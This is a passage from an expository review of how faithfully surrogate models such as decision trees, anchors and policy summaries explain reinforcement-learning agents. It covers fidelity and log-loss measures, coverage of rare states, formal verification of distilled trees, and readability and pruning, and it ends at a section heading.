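The difference is especially important when the agent really does act at random. Suppose an agent goes left 70% of the time in some state and right 30%. A surrogate that always goes left will match 70% of its actions. A perfect copy will match only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is also how often the agent would repeat its own action if it faced the same state twice. The perfect copy therefore has lower fidelity than a surrogate that captures none of the randomness.

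For a doctor or for many commercial systems, the agent's probabilities are not available to compare with the surrogate's. Researchers can instead use log loss, the average of −log π̂(a | s) over the actions the agent took. Lower values are better. For the agent above, the perfect copy has a log loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and a surrogate that gives both actions a probability of 50% has 0.69. A surrogate that gives "left" a probability of 90% correctly identifies the agent's most likely action, but it has a worse log loss of 0.76 because its probability for "left" is too high.

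Log loss also needs a baseline. Ezaki and colleagues compared each surrogate with a model that received the number of other agents on the circle but not their positions. A surrogate had to beat this model to show that it had learned how the agents respond to those positions.

Random variation in the agent also limits how close a surrogate can appear to be. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, the distribution of answers shifted by about 9% in total-variation distance. Some of this shift is probably sampling error, since they compared batches of only 16 answers, which will differ by chance even if the underlying probabilities are the same. A distance of about this size between a surrogate and a single batch would not show that the surrogate is wrong.

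For continuous actions, such as forces, the usual measures are the average squared error and R², which is 1 minus the ratio of that error to the variance of the agent's actions. R² already includes a baseline, because a surrogate that always predicts the agent's average force has an R² of 0. Requiring exact matches is too strict even for some numbered actions. If 100 numbered actions stand for finely graded forces, choosing action 51 instead of 50 hardly matters, but fidelity counts it as a complete miss.

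### Training a surrogate to agree

VIPER gives most weight to states where a bad action would cost a lot of reward. Liu and colleagues argue that this leads it away from the goal of explanation, and their alternative, FIPE (short for fidelity-induced policy extraction), adds agreement to the objective. It replaces the usual return with

U − η(π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))²,

where U is the return from that point on and η sets the importance of agreement. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 and the tree would never take it, the penalty is 0.81η. If the tree would always take it, the penalty is only 0.01η.

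Optimising this objective exactly is too hard for a complex game, so FIPE approximates it. The agent and the surrogate share control during play, and the agent's share shrinks over time. After each round, the algorithm fits a new surrogate to the enlarged dataset and keeps it if its adjusted return is higher than the old one's. It also stores up to ten surrogates, compares them in short trials and drops the weakest.

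Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on StarCraft II battles between equal teams of marines, with three per side in the 3m task and eight in 8m. They measured the surrogate's fidelity on the agent's states and its win rate when it was in control, averaging both over ten training runs. Besides trees, they tried a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the agent's action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the actions with boundaries placed as far as possible from the examples on either side.

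| Surrogate | 3m: fidelity | 3m: games won | 8m: fidelity | 8m: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, SVM | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

On 3m, FIPE's tree describes the agent much better than VIPER's and also wins more often. VIPER's tree matched fewer of the agent's actions than DAgger's but won about as many games, as one would expect from a method that trades agreement for reward.

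On 8m, fidelity barely predicts performance. The five surrogates' fidelity scores are within 2.6 percentage points of one another, but their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%. VIPER's tree and the SVM match the agent about equally often, but one loses nearly every game while the other wins most of them. The tree with the highest fidelity wins only 24.0% of its games.

There are at least two possible reasons. The surrogates may make their mistakes in different states, and mistakes in some states do much more harm than in others. Or they may do similarly well in the agent's states but differ in how they handle unfamiliar states once they are in control. Measuring fidelity on the states each surrogate reaches when it is in control would help distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often a constant rule would match the agent, so it's unclear whether 77% on 8m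 is a good score or close to what a surrogate could get without learning much.

The 3m results are good evidence for FIPE as a whole but weaker evidence for its fidelity term, because FIPE also differs from VIPER in how the agent and the surrogate share control and in its trials between stored surrogates. Liu and colleagues did not test FIPE without the fidelity term, so some of the improvement may come from these other differences.

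### Surrogates built from Shapley values

A series of methods that began with SILVER also makes a clear case for reporting both measures. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) designed SILVER in *From Explainability to Interpretability* to turn explanations of single decisions into a rule for the whole policy. It uses Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the features that contributed to it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the agent's output when that feature's value becomes known, across all possible orders of revealing the features.

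SILVER has four steps:

1. Run the agent, record the states it visits, and calculate the Shapley value of every feature in each state. Each state then has a list of numbers showing how its features influenced the agent.
2. Sort these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, so that each cluster contains states in which the features had similar effects.
3. For each pair of clusters, look for a boundary point, a list that is equally far from the centres of both.
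4. Look up the states that these boundary points came from and use linear regression to fit a boundary between the actions.

Li and colleagues applied this to agents trained with three algorithms on cart-pole and mountain car. Every cart-pole surrogate earned the maximum return of 500. On mountain car, two of the three surrogates outperformed their agents, and all three had more consistent returns. Li and colleagues did not report fidelity. They present the greater consistency as an advantage, which it is for a controller, but a surrogate whose returns vary much less than its agent's is probably not behaving like the agent.

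A fidelity test would also have checked the printed rules. For the PPO agent on mountain car, the rule is to accelerate left if 0.35 × position − velocity − 0.3 is above zero and right otherwise. In the standard version of the task, position never exceeds 0.6 and speed never exceeds 0.07, so the expression is always negative and the car would always accelerate right, which can't get it up the hill because the engine is too weak. The researchers presumably rescaled the features before fitting the rule, but a reader who applied it to the unscaled position and velocity would get the wrong action whenever the agent accelerates left.

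Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to games with more actions. SILVER can infer the action on each side of a boundary from the clusters when there are only two actions, but with many actions a state may lie near several clusters. Qian and Zhao therefore query the agent at each boundary point and label the point with the action it chooses. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled points.

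This leaves very little training data. Nine actions form 36 pairs and 18 form 153, so the Ms. Pac-Man surrogates trained on 36 states and the Road Runner surrogates on 153, even though the researchers had recorded 1,000 episodes per agent. The selected states are also unusual by design, because they lie where the clusters meet, so a surrogate that fits them well may still be wrong about the agent's ordinary decisions.

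In the results, fidelity did not always match performance. A logistic regression for the PPO agent on Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. A tree for an agent trained with DQN (the deep Q-network algorithm) on Road Runner outperformed its agent with a fidelity of only 54.7%. Such a tree might be worth using as a controller, but it disagrees with nearly half of the agent's decisions, so its rules can't explain them. A fidelity of 82.9% is not necessarily good either. If the PPO agent chose one action 80% of the time, a rule that always predicted that action would have a fidelity of 80%, only slightly below the logistic regression's.

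ReShap, the later method of Qian and colleagues, trains the surrogate on every state in the recorded episodes and no longer selects boundary points. It uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter to the agent. Qian and colleagues report fidelity for each combination of game, training algorithm and surrogate, along with the surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. The table shows the returns, except for the A2C agents that took only one action.

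| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

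Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, its formula gives 6.76, which ReShap rounds to action 7. Qian and Zhao's earlier version always rounded down, which would have given action 6. The surrogate's fidelity therefore depends partly on a rounding convention that has nothing to do with the agent. The numbering of the actions is also arbitrary, so averaging actions 4 and 12 doesn't produce a sensible compromise between them.

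The largest percentages need some caution because returns on the lunar lander can be negative or close to zero, and a percentage of a return near zero can be very large. Qian and colleagues describe the DQN agent as one of the weaker ones, and its return was probably small, given the figure of −1,471%. The logistic regression's 198.4% may therefore represent a modest improvement in points. The tree still earned much less than the logistic regression, even though it agreed with this agent more often, as the first section described.

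Qian and colleagues measured fidelity and return on the full ReShap trees, but their figures show the trees cut to a depth of three, which allows at most seven tests. The printed trees may therefore match the agent less often than the reported fidelity implies.

### Agreement state by state and behaviour over time

Fidelity treats each state separately, so it can miss differences that only appear over several steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a pole-balancing study, shows how this can happen. Its agent was a neural network that applies any force between −3 and 3. The researchers collected training data while adding random noise to the network's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling and showed how the network recovers. They then fitted a tree with a maximum depth of seven. One of its inputs combined the pole's angle and angular velocity,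 so the tree could respond to both with a single test.

When the researchers gave the network and the tree the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely followed the network's. The tree also kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. It seemed to be an excellent surrogate by both agreement and return, but when it was in control, it repeatedly reversed its push, producing the rapid jumps in force described in the first section.

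Small errors near the balance point probably explain much of this. If the network applies a force of 0.1 and the tree applies −0.1, the squared error is 0.04, which is tiny compared with the full range of forces, but the tree is pushing in the opposite direction. If the pole then crosses one of the tree's thresholds, the tree reverses its push, and the cycle repeats. These reversals barely affect the average error over recorded states, but anyone watching the cart would notice them.

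A direct way to detect the problem is to count how often each policy reverses its force while in control, as Bratko did for his student and the controller that imitated him. The researchers who built the tree list this count among their measures and also look at how far the pole swings. Their figures for the swing are inconsistent. They report that the pole moves between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians and also that it stays within the failure limit of 0.209 radians. The study is therefore better evidence for the rapid switching than for how steadily the tree holds the pole.

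### What a fidelity claim needs

No single number can cover all of this. Ezaki and colleagues come closest to a full set of tests, since they compared their surrogates with a baseline, checked whether the training data covered the states that arise in operation, and then tested one surrogate on new runs. Their surrogates were meant to save the cost of querying language models, however, and not to be read. For a surrogate that is supposed to explain an agent, a claim of high fidelity needs the following measurements:

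1. **Agreement on new episodes.** The main figure should come from the agent's states. If readers will use the surrogate to predict a sequence of events, they also need the figure for the states that the surrogate reaches itself.
2. **The score of a trivial rule.** This is usually the agent's most common action, or its previous action if the surrogate can see it.
3. **Agreement for each action.** If an agent brakes in 2% of states, a surrogate that never brakes can still have a fidelity of 98%. (The next section deals with rare states.)
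4. **A comparison of probabilities or quantities where these exist.** For an agent that acts partly at random, this should include how much its own choices vary when it faces the same state again.
5. **Behaviour in control.** This means the returns of both policies in points, not only as a ratio, and how often each policy changes its action.
6. **The size of the surrogate that earned these scores.** If the published version is smaller, it needs its own fidelity score.

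## In which situations does a surrogate's explanation apply?

Suppose a driving agent visits 1,000 states in a test, and 20 of them are emergencies in which something blocks the road. A surrogate tree picks the same action as the agent in all 980 ordinary states but in none of the emergencies. Its fidelity is 98%, but it can't explain the agent's decisions in the emergencies, which are the ones an accident investigator would ask about.

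In each emergency, the tree still predicts that the agent will keep the same speed, on the grounds that the road is straight and the car is under the speed limit. Every test on that path is true of the situation, so the investigator can't tell from the tree that the agent actually braked.

Coverage is the set or share of situations to which an explanation applies. It can refer to the states in the surrogate's training data, the states where the surrogate agrees with the agent, or the states a reader is shown, and these can be very different. The training data may include many emergencies, but a small tree can use all its branches on ordinary driving and get the emergencies wrong. If a reader looks at ten states picked at random, there is an 82% chance that none is an emergency, however well the tree handles emergencies.

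### Fidelity by region

Overall fidelity is a weighted average of the fidelity in each region of the state space:

F = Σₖ wₖFₖ,

where wₖ is the share of tested states in region k and Fₖ is the fidelity there. For the driving tree, this is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%. A tree that matched the agent in every emergency but made 20 mistakes on empty roads would have the same score. Reporting the two regions separately tells these trees apart.

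Rare regions supply too little test data on their own, so a researcher who cares about emergencies has to collect or simulate more of them. Even if a tree matched the agent in all 20 emergencies, its true disagreement rate there could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound, if the 20 states are independent).

A surrogate can match decisions about some groups of people better than decisions about others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports significant gaps of this kind in surrogates for classifiers. Limiting the surrogate to fewer features, a common way to make it readable, may widen the gap substantially. A surrogate for a doctor could likewise match the doctor's decisions well overall but poorly for older patients.

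### Withholding an explanation

One remedy is to withhold the explanation where the surrogate is unreliable. If the agent's action is known, a program can compare it with the surrogate tree's action and hide the tree's path when they differ. This also works for a doctor's past decisions, because the record contains the action.

A surrogate matching the agent's action in one state is fairly weak evidence that its explanation applies there, though. If a leaf agrees with the agent in only half of its held-out states, its path is a poor explanation even in the states where they agree. It is safer to withhold explanations from every leaf whose fidelity on held-out states is below some threshold. The same rule works for predictions made before the agent's action is known.

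A surrogate that can abstain needs two scores: the share of states in which it gives an explanation, and its fidelity in those states. If it were scored on fidelity alone, it could get a perfect score by explaining only the easy cases. If the driving tree abstains in emergencies, it explains 98% of states with perfect fidelity. Abstaining keeps the tree from misleading the investigator, but leaves the agent's braking unexplained.

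### Local surrogates and anchors

A local surrogate tries to explain the agent's behavior around one state instead of everywhere. LIME, a widely used method, generates many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs.

Local surrogates can also be wrong about the input they are meant to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted surrogates of this general kind around 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Compared with always predicting the network's average probability, the surrogates removed about 74% of the error overall but only 26% near the point. Only about 4% of the sampled points were that close, so they had little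 influence on the fit or the overall score. Points near a boundary are hard to explain, and surrogates may do better elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to check a local surrogate's accuracy close to the point it explains.

Readers also can't tell how far a local explanation extends. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, addressed this with rules that state their own limits. An anchor is a list of conditions that is enough, on its own, to make the model's answer almost certain. They define two measures:

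precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

A rule that explains a model's answer to one input can be tested on random inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The rule's precision is how often the model gives that same answer when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%.

The algorithm starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage and queries the model more often when it is hard to tell which are better. Among the rules that are precise enough, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

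Anchors were developed for classifiers, but the definitions also work for a policy that chooses from a list of actions. In the driving example, an anchor might be "if an obstacle is within 20 metres and the speed is above 30 km/h, the agent brakes". Suppose this rule applies in 12 of the 1,000 states, all of them emergencies, and the agent brakes in all 12. The rule's coverage is only 1.2%, but it covers 60% of the emergencies. Twelve matches are too few to establish a precision of 95% at 95% confidence, which would take about 59 in a row, so the algorithm generates more states that satisfy the rule and queries the agent in each.

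Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people know when an explanation applies. They asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new cases, or to choose "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. For a model that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the students made predictions in 43% of cases after seeing one anchor, all of them right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions in 89% of cases, and 68% of those were right. With LIME they therefore made more correct predictions in total, about 61% of all cases, but they were also wrong in about 28%. For the driving agent, more "I don't know" answers would probably be better than that many confident mistakes.

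Anchors did not always lead to higher precision than LIME. On the income task, precision after two explanations was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On a task about predicting rearrest, precision was about 98% with either method after one explanation, but after two it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME.

Anchors are weakest in the cases where the driving tree fails. Ribeiro and colleagues note that rare answers and inputs near a decision boundary may need long rules that apply to almost nothing else. One of their examples has nine conditions, including the person's country, age, race and occupation, for a prediction the model made with a probability of only 57%. That rule shows that the case was close, but it reveals little else about the model.

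The measured precision also depends on which inputs the algorithm generates. In an experiment with census data, Burger found that two common ways of altering inputs produced impossible records, such as ones with negative capital gains, about 73% of the time. If an anchor's test states include cars in impossible positions, its precision may not describe the agent's behaviour on real roads.

### Trees of future actions

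An agent's future states depend on its actions, so with a simulator, "local" can be defined more naturally as the states the agent could reach from its current one. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) builds a tree from these states. Each node is an action the agent may take, and each branch leads to a possible next action, whereas the nodes in a decision tree are tests on the current state.

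The algorithm starts many simulations in the same state and has them take the agent's preferred action. Random events then lead them to different states. The algorithm groups the simulations by what the agent would do next, starting with a single branch for the most common action. If forcing all the simulations into that branch would reduce value too much, by the agent's estimates, the algorithm adds a branch for the next most common action, and so on up to a limit. It repeats this at every step. Each node shows how likely the agent is to reach it and some of the states that lead there.

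Mern and colleagues tried this on a network that decides the order in which cities receive vaccines during an epidemic. The network's average score was −149.8, compared with −152.2 for the trees and −184.2 for a LIME surrogate. The average states at each node suggested that the network gave priority to cities with many people still susceptible, rather than those with the most infections.

The scores may somewhat overstate how faithful the trees are, because the original network still chose each action during these tests and the tree only limited which actions it could choose. The LIME surrogate apparently had no such help. Mern and colleagues did not report how often the trees predicted the network's actions.

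These trees can leave out rare events too. The vaccine trees used 2,000 simulations, and the algorithm stopped extending any branch with fewer than 250. An emergency that occurred in 2% of simulations would appear in only 40, so the tree might show the agent's first response but nothing after it. Building another tree that starts in the emergency solves this, but someone has to know which emergency to ask about.

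### A losing start that tests missed

Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong shows how a surrogate can fail in a state that ordinary tests never reach. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from a neural network, and both played perfectly in 250-step test games. The researchers then used Z3, a program that looks for solutions to logical and numerical constraints, to check whether the tree could ever lose.

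The check is possible because the tree divides the state space into boxes and always takes the same action within a box, and because the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces. The condition that the ball gets past the paddle can therefore be written as a set of linear inequalities, and Z3 searches for a starting state that satisfies them. The researchers only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to every later bounce.

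This search found the losing start mentioned in the first section. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by lengthening the paddle or by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Z3 verified each fix in under five seconds.

The original network did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, so anyone who read the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly blamed the network. It is more dangerous to assume that the network never loses because the repaired tree provably never does. The network might lose from some other starting state, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing.

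A proof about the tree applies only to the tree, which is enough if the tree replaces the network. If the network stays in control, the proof needs a second step that connects the tree to the network. *VESPA* (2026) avoids this problem by verifying and adapting the same policy that will be deployed.

### When a proof carries over to the agent

That step needs a limit on how much the tree and the network disagree. Suppose both start in the same state and meet the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The network can therefore reach a bad state that the tree avoids only if they have disagreed at least once. This gives

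p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε,

where p is the probability of something bad happening in an episode, H is the number of steps, and ε is the average share of steps on which the two disagree.

If the tree provably never fails, this argument shows the same for the network only when ε is exactly zero. A fidelity of 99.9% in tests is not enough, because the remaining 0.1% could include a state in which the network fails.

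Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, state this bound and show how weak it can be. They studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They trained a tree of about 1,800 tests to imitate each drone's network. For teams of five, the trees' average fidelity was 97.9%. They then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of various events. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit they had set.

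With ε at 0.021 and episodes of 200 steps, the bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The bound would guarantee the 1% limit only if the tree and the network disagreed on at most one decision in about 29,000. This assumes that only one drone can depart from its tree. If any of the five can, they could disagree on at most about one decision in 143,000.

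Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the calculated probabilities.

| Event | Calculated from trees | Measured with networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the safety properties transfer from the trees to the networks. The numbers are close, and they are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide when they start from random positions. But that evidence comes from running the networks, which would have given the same estimate without any trees. The proof adds little, especially since PRISM did not analyse the trees exactly. Its model sometimes takes a random action to reflect the trees' errors, and it replaces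 some of the drones with statistical approximations. Farooq and Iqbal say that they do not claim a guaranteed upper limit, and that other starting positions, such as tightly clustered drones, could be less safe.

They also found that only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred within two cells of another drone, while 68% occurred where at least three other drones were in communication range. They argue that this is why the safety results match so well. But the 7% is the share of disagreements that occurred near another drone, not how often the trees and networks disagree there. If 20% of all states are that close to another drone, the trees disagree with the networks in about 0.7% of those states. If only 1% are, they disagree in about 15%. They do not report fidelity by region, which would settle this.

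A bound on how far apart the surrogate and the agent end up is more useful than one on how often they differ. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) measures this distance for networks that control a pendulum, a car and a cart-pole from images. Such networks are too complex to verify directly, so the researchers trained smaller networks that use positions and velocities, and calculated every state these could reach. They then ran the original and the surrogate from the same random starts and recorded the largest gap between their paths in each run.

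With 99 such runs, the gap from a new random start will be no larger than the 95th smallest gap at least 95% of the time. This result comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction and holds however the gaps are distributed. The researchers widen the surrogate's set of reachable states by this gap. If the surrogate stays within 0.5 metres of the centre and the gap is 0.1 metres, the original stays within 0.6 metres with 95% confidence. Small disagreements do no harm if the surrogate has enough margin to absorb them.

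The surrogates in this study are not readable, but the same argument would work for a tree. The confidence applies only to starts drawn at random from a chosen distribution, so a rare losing start, like the one near the edge of the Pong screen, could easily be among the other 5%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a similar step for prediction errors, adding the measured disagreement to a guarantee about the surrogate. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does without a surrogate. It uses verification tools to find which actions an aircraft collision-avoidance network might take, and bases the guarantee on those actions.

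### Showing readers selected episodes

Instead of a tree, a researcher can show readers a policy summary, which is a small set of states or episodes chosen as examples of what the agent does. One common approach, according to a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), picks states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. VIPER weights its training data by the same difference. Another approach measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability across the actions.

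A reader of a policy summary has to guess what the agent would do in states the summary leaves out, so its coverage depends on how people generalise. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing this. Readers can imitate, copying the action from a similar example, or they can infer the agent's goal and predict how it would pursue it. The study tested summaries suited to each method by asking 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine new states.

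In one task, the agent chose among four treatments for simulated HIV patients, whose blood tests appeared as bar charts with disguised names. Of the participants, 78% described imitating and only one described inferring a goal. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary built for imitation and 33% with the one built for inferring goals, while 25% would be correct by guessing.

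In the other task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitating, and the rest were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference to accuracy, which was 38% with one and 37% with the other, against 20% for guessing. But people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. This doesn't prove that looking for goals caused the better predictions, because people who understood the task better may also have been more likely to notice the goal.

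How a reader generalises from a summary of the agent's behaviour matters a great deal for rare states. If the summary doesn't include an emergency, a reader who imitates has no example to copy, while a reader who infers a goal will still make a prediction, perhaps that the agent will brake to avoid damage. That prediction will be wrong if the agent never learned to handle emergencies.

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) presents REACT, a method that searches for starting states that reveal unusual behaviour. It first runs the agent from ten random starting positions. It scores each episode by how much it differs from the others in its path, the share of positions it visits, and the agent's average confidence in its actions. It then alters and recombines the starting positions, keeps the ten with the highest scores,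 and repeats this for 40 generations.

In the REACT evaluation, "fidelity" means roughly how much the returns of the selected episodes vary, not how well a surrogate agrees with an agent. On a grid with holes, REACT scored 2.13 and random starts scored 1.49. For a robot arm early in training, REACT scored 0.84 and random starts scored 0.11. At two later points in the arm's training, random starts scored slightly higher than REACT, first 1.68 to 1.37 and then 0.17 to 0.14.

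These results suggest that the search is most useful for agents that still behave inconsistently. The study did not test any people, so it doesn't show whether watching the episodes helps readers understand an agent better. Varied returns are also an imperfect sign of a good summary. If an agent fails from one start in a thousand, including this failure among ten episodes is informative, but a reader who isn't told how rare it is may conclude that the agent fails 10% of the time.

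Searching for unusual starting conditions could also help with the driving tree. REACT changed only the agent's starting position, but a similar search could vary the obstacles and traffic. If it found 2,000 emergencies instead of 20, a researcher could measure the tree's fidelity in emergencies more reliably and use some of them to train a better tree.

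## Can a surrogate be small enough to read and still match the agent?

A tree that handles emergencies as well as ordinary driving will usually be larger, and so harder to read. In Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones, a tree limited to 10 tests in a row matched its network in 91.2% of held-out states. Raising the limit to 15 increased the match to 97.9%, and raising it to 20 increased it to 98.3%. That last gain of 0.4 percentage points took the tree for a single drone from about 1,800 tests to about 4,200.

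Each test is a simple comparison, so in principle anyone could follow the tree. But at five seconds per test, reading the smaller tree once would take two and a half hours, and a team of five drones has five such trees. The reader would also have to remember how the tests fit together.

### One path or the whole tree

To explain a single action, a reader needs only the path to one leaf. In the 15-level drone tree, a path has at most 15 tests, less than 1% of the tests in the tree. Paths can often be simplified because their tests overlap, and a path of any length reduces to at most one range of values per feature. In one state, the lunar-lander tree of Qian and colleagues checks that the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, that the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and then that the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The last test makes the first one unnecessary, so the tree fires the main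 engine because the craft is descending at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

A path explains why the tree chose an action in one state, but not when the tree chooses that action in general. To learn that, a reader has to find every leaf that gives the action. The drone tree has about 1,801 leaves and five actions, an average of 360 leaves per action. A reader can also learn little from a path about what would happen if one of its tests came out differently, because the other branch may lead to hundreds of further tests.

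Farooq and Iqbal intend the full trees for a computer to check. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This is a sensible way to study one hazard, but a full-length path has 15 tests, so a subtree this small may contain only one or two of the longer paths. An auditor learns how the drone behaves in a few dangerous situations and almost nothing about the rest. The 97.9% fidelity is for the whole tree, which nobody is likely to read.

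### Measuring readability without people

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often count nodes instead. A node count doesn't distinguish between one path and the whole tree, and it can't be used to compare a tree with a weighted sum. In their study of roughly 40,000 compact imitators, Kohler and colleagues used two measures that work for any type of policy. These follow machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's distinction between the effort of working out one action and the effort of reading the entire policy. They measured the first by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by the size of the program in bytes.

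Both measures depend heavily on the software. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) timed trees with 64 tests, extracted with a method called INTERPRETER. The trees took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs and 236 in a standard software library, although they made the same decisions.

For the 2025 study, the researchers therefore "unfolded" every policy, which means writing out each comparison and calculation as a line of plain Python. Without this step, policies of the same type received nearly the same scores whatever their size. One unfolded policy for the mountain car calculates a score for each of three actions, where x is the car's position and v is its velocity:

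- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. When the car is at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes it right.

Kohler and colleagues compared 15 versions of four types of policy: weighted sums like this one, ordinary trees, trees with slanted splits, and very small neural networks. When they measured readability by time per action, trees were more readable than networks, which agrees with earlier studies of human readers. When they measured it by program size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type offered the best compromise between readability and reward on every task. A small network did best on the lunar lander and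 a tree on Pong.

The number of input features was the strongest predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and half-cheetah, which has 17. No compact policy solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

These measures are probably more reliable for comparing two trees with the same inputs than for comparing a tree with a formula. A computer can multiply 30.830 by 0.02 about as quickly as it can compare two numbers, but most people can't, so the time per action is likely to make weighted sums look easier to read than they are. Program size can even increase when a program becomes easier to read, as it does when "s[0]" is replaced with "car_position".

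Neither measure reflects whether a reader can find a simpler description of the policy. The mountain-car formulas choose left if the velocity in the example is −0.02 instead of 0.02. A reader who tries a few values may notice that, near the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes the car the way it is already moving. This explains the policy much better than the three formulas do, but the program's time and size would be the same even if no such description existed.

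Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They also found that networks with better scores take less time to verify formally. Their own study had no participants. It plots readability against reward instead of fidelity, so it doesn't show how much agreement with the agent a shorter program loses.

### Pruning a large tree

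Another approach is to train a large tree and then cut it down. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three ways to do this, starting from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The first removes everything below a chosen depth. The second removes splits within groups of examples that nearly all have the same action. The third runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and removes the least-visited nodes. It then measures the return again and rejects the cut if the return has fallen too far. After every cut, neighbouring leaves that give the same action are merged, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

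Pruning by visits worked best on most tasks. The table shows some of the steps for a lunar lander with continuous engine control.

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Some of this difference may be chance, because the standard deviations of these returns range from 91 to 150 points. Still, removing 97% of the leaves lowered the average return by only about 30 points, so most of the original branches probably contributed little to landing the craft. On acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, pruning sometimes increased the return. On most tasks, pruning past a certain point lowered the return sharply.

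This is encouraging for anyone who wants a compact controller, but the study didn't measure how often the pruned trees chose the same action as the network. Pruning by visits also makes the branches for rare situations, such as the driving agent's emergencies, some of the first candidates for removal, and they are kept only if removing them lowers the return enough.

The same procedure could produce better explanations if it rejected any cut that reduced agreement with the agent too much, and checked agreement separately in rare situations. The resulting trees would probably be larger than those in the table.

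### The best possible small tree

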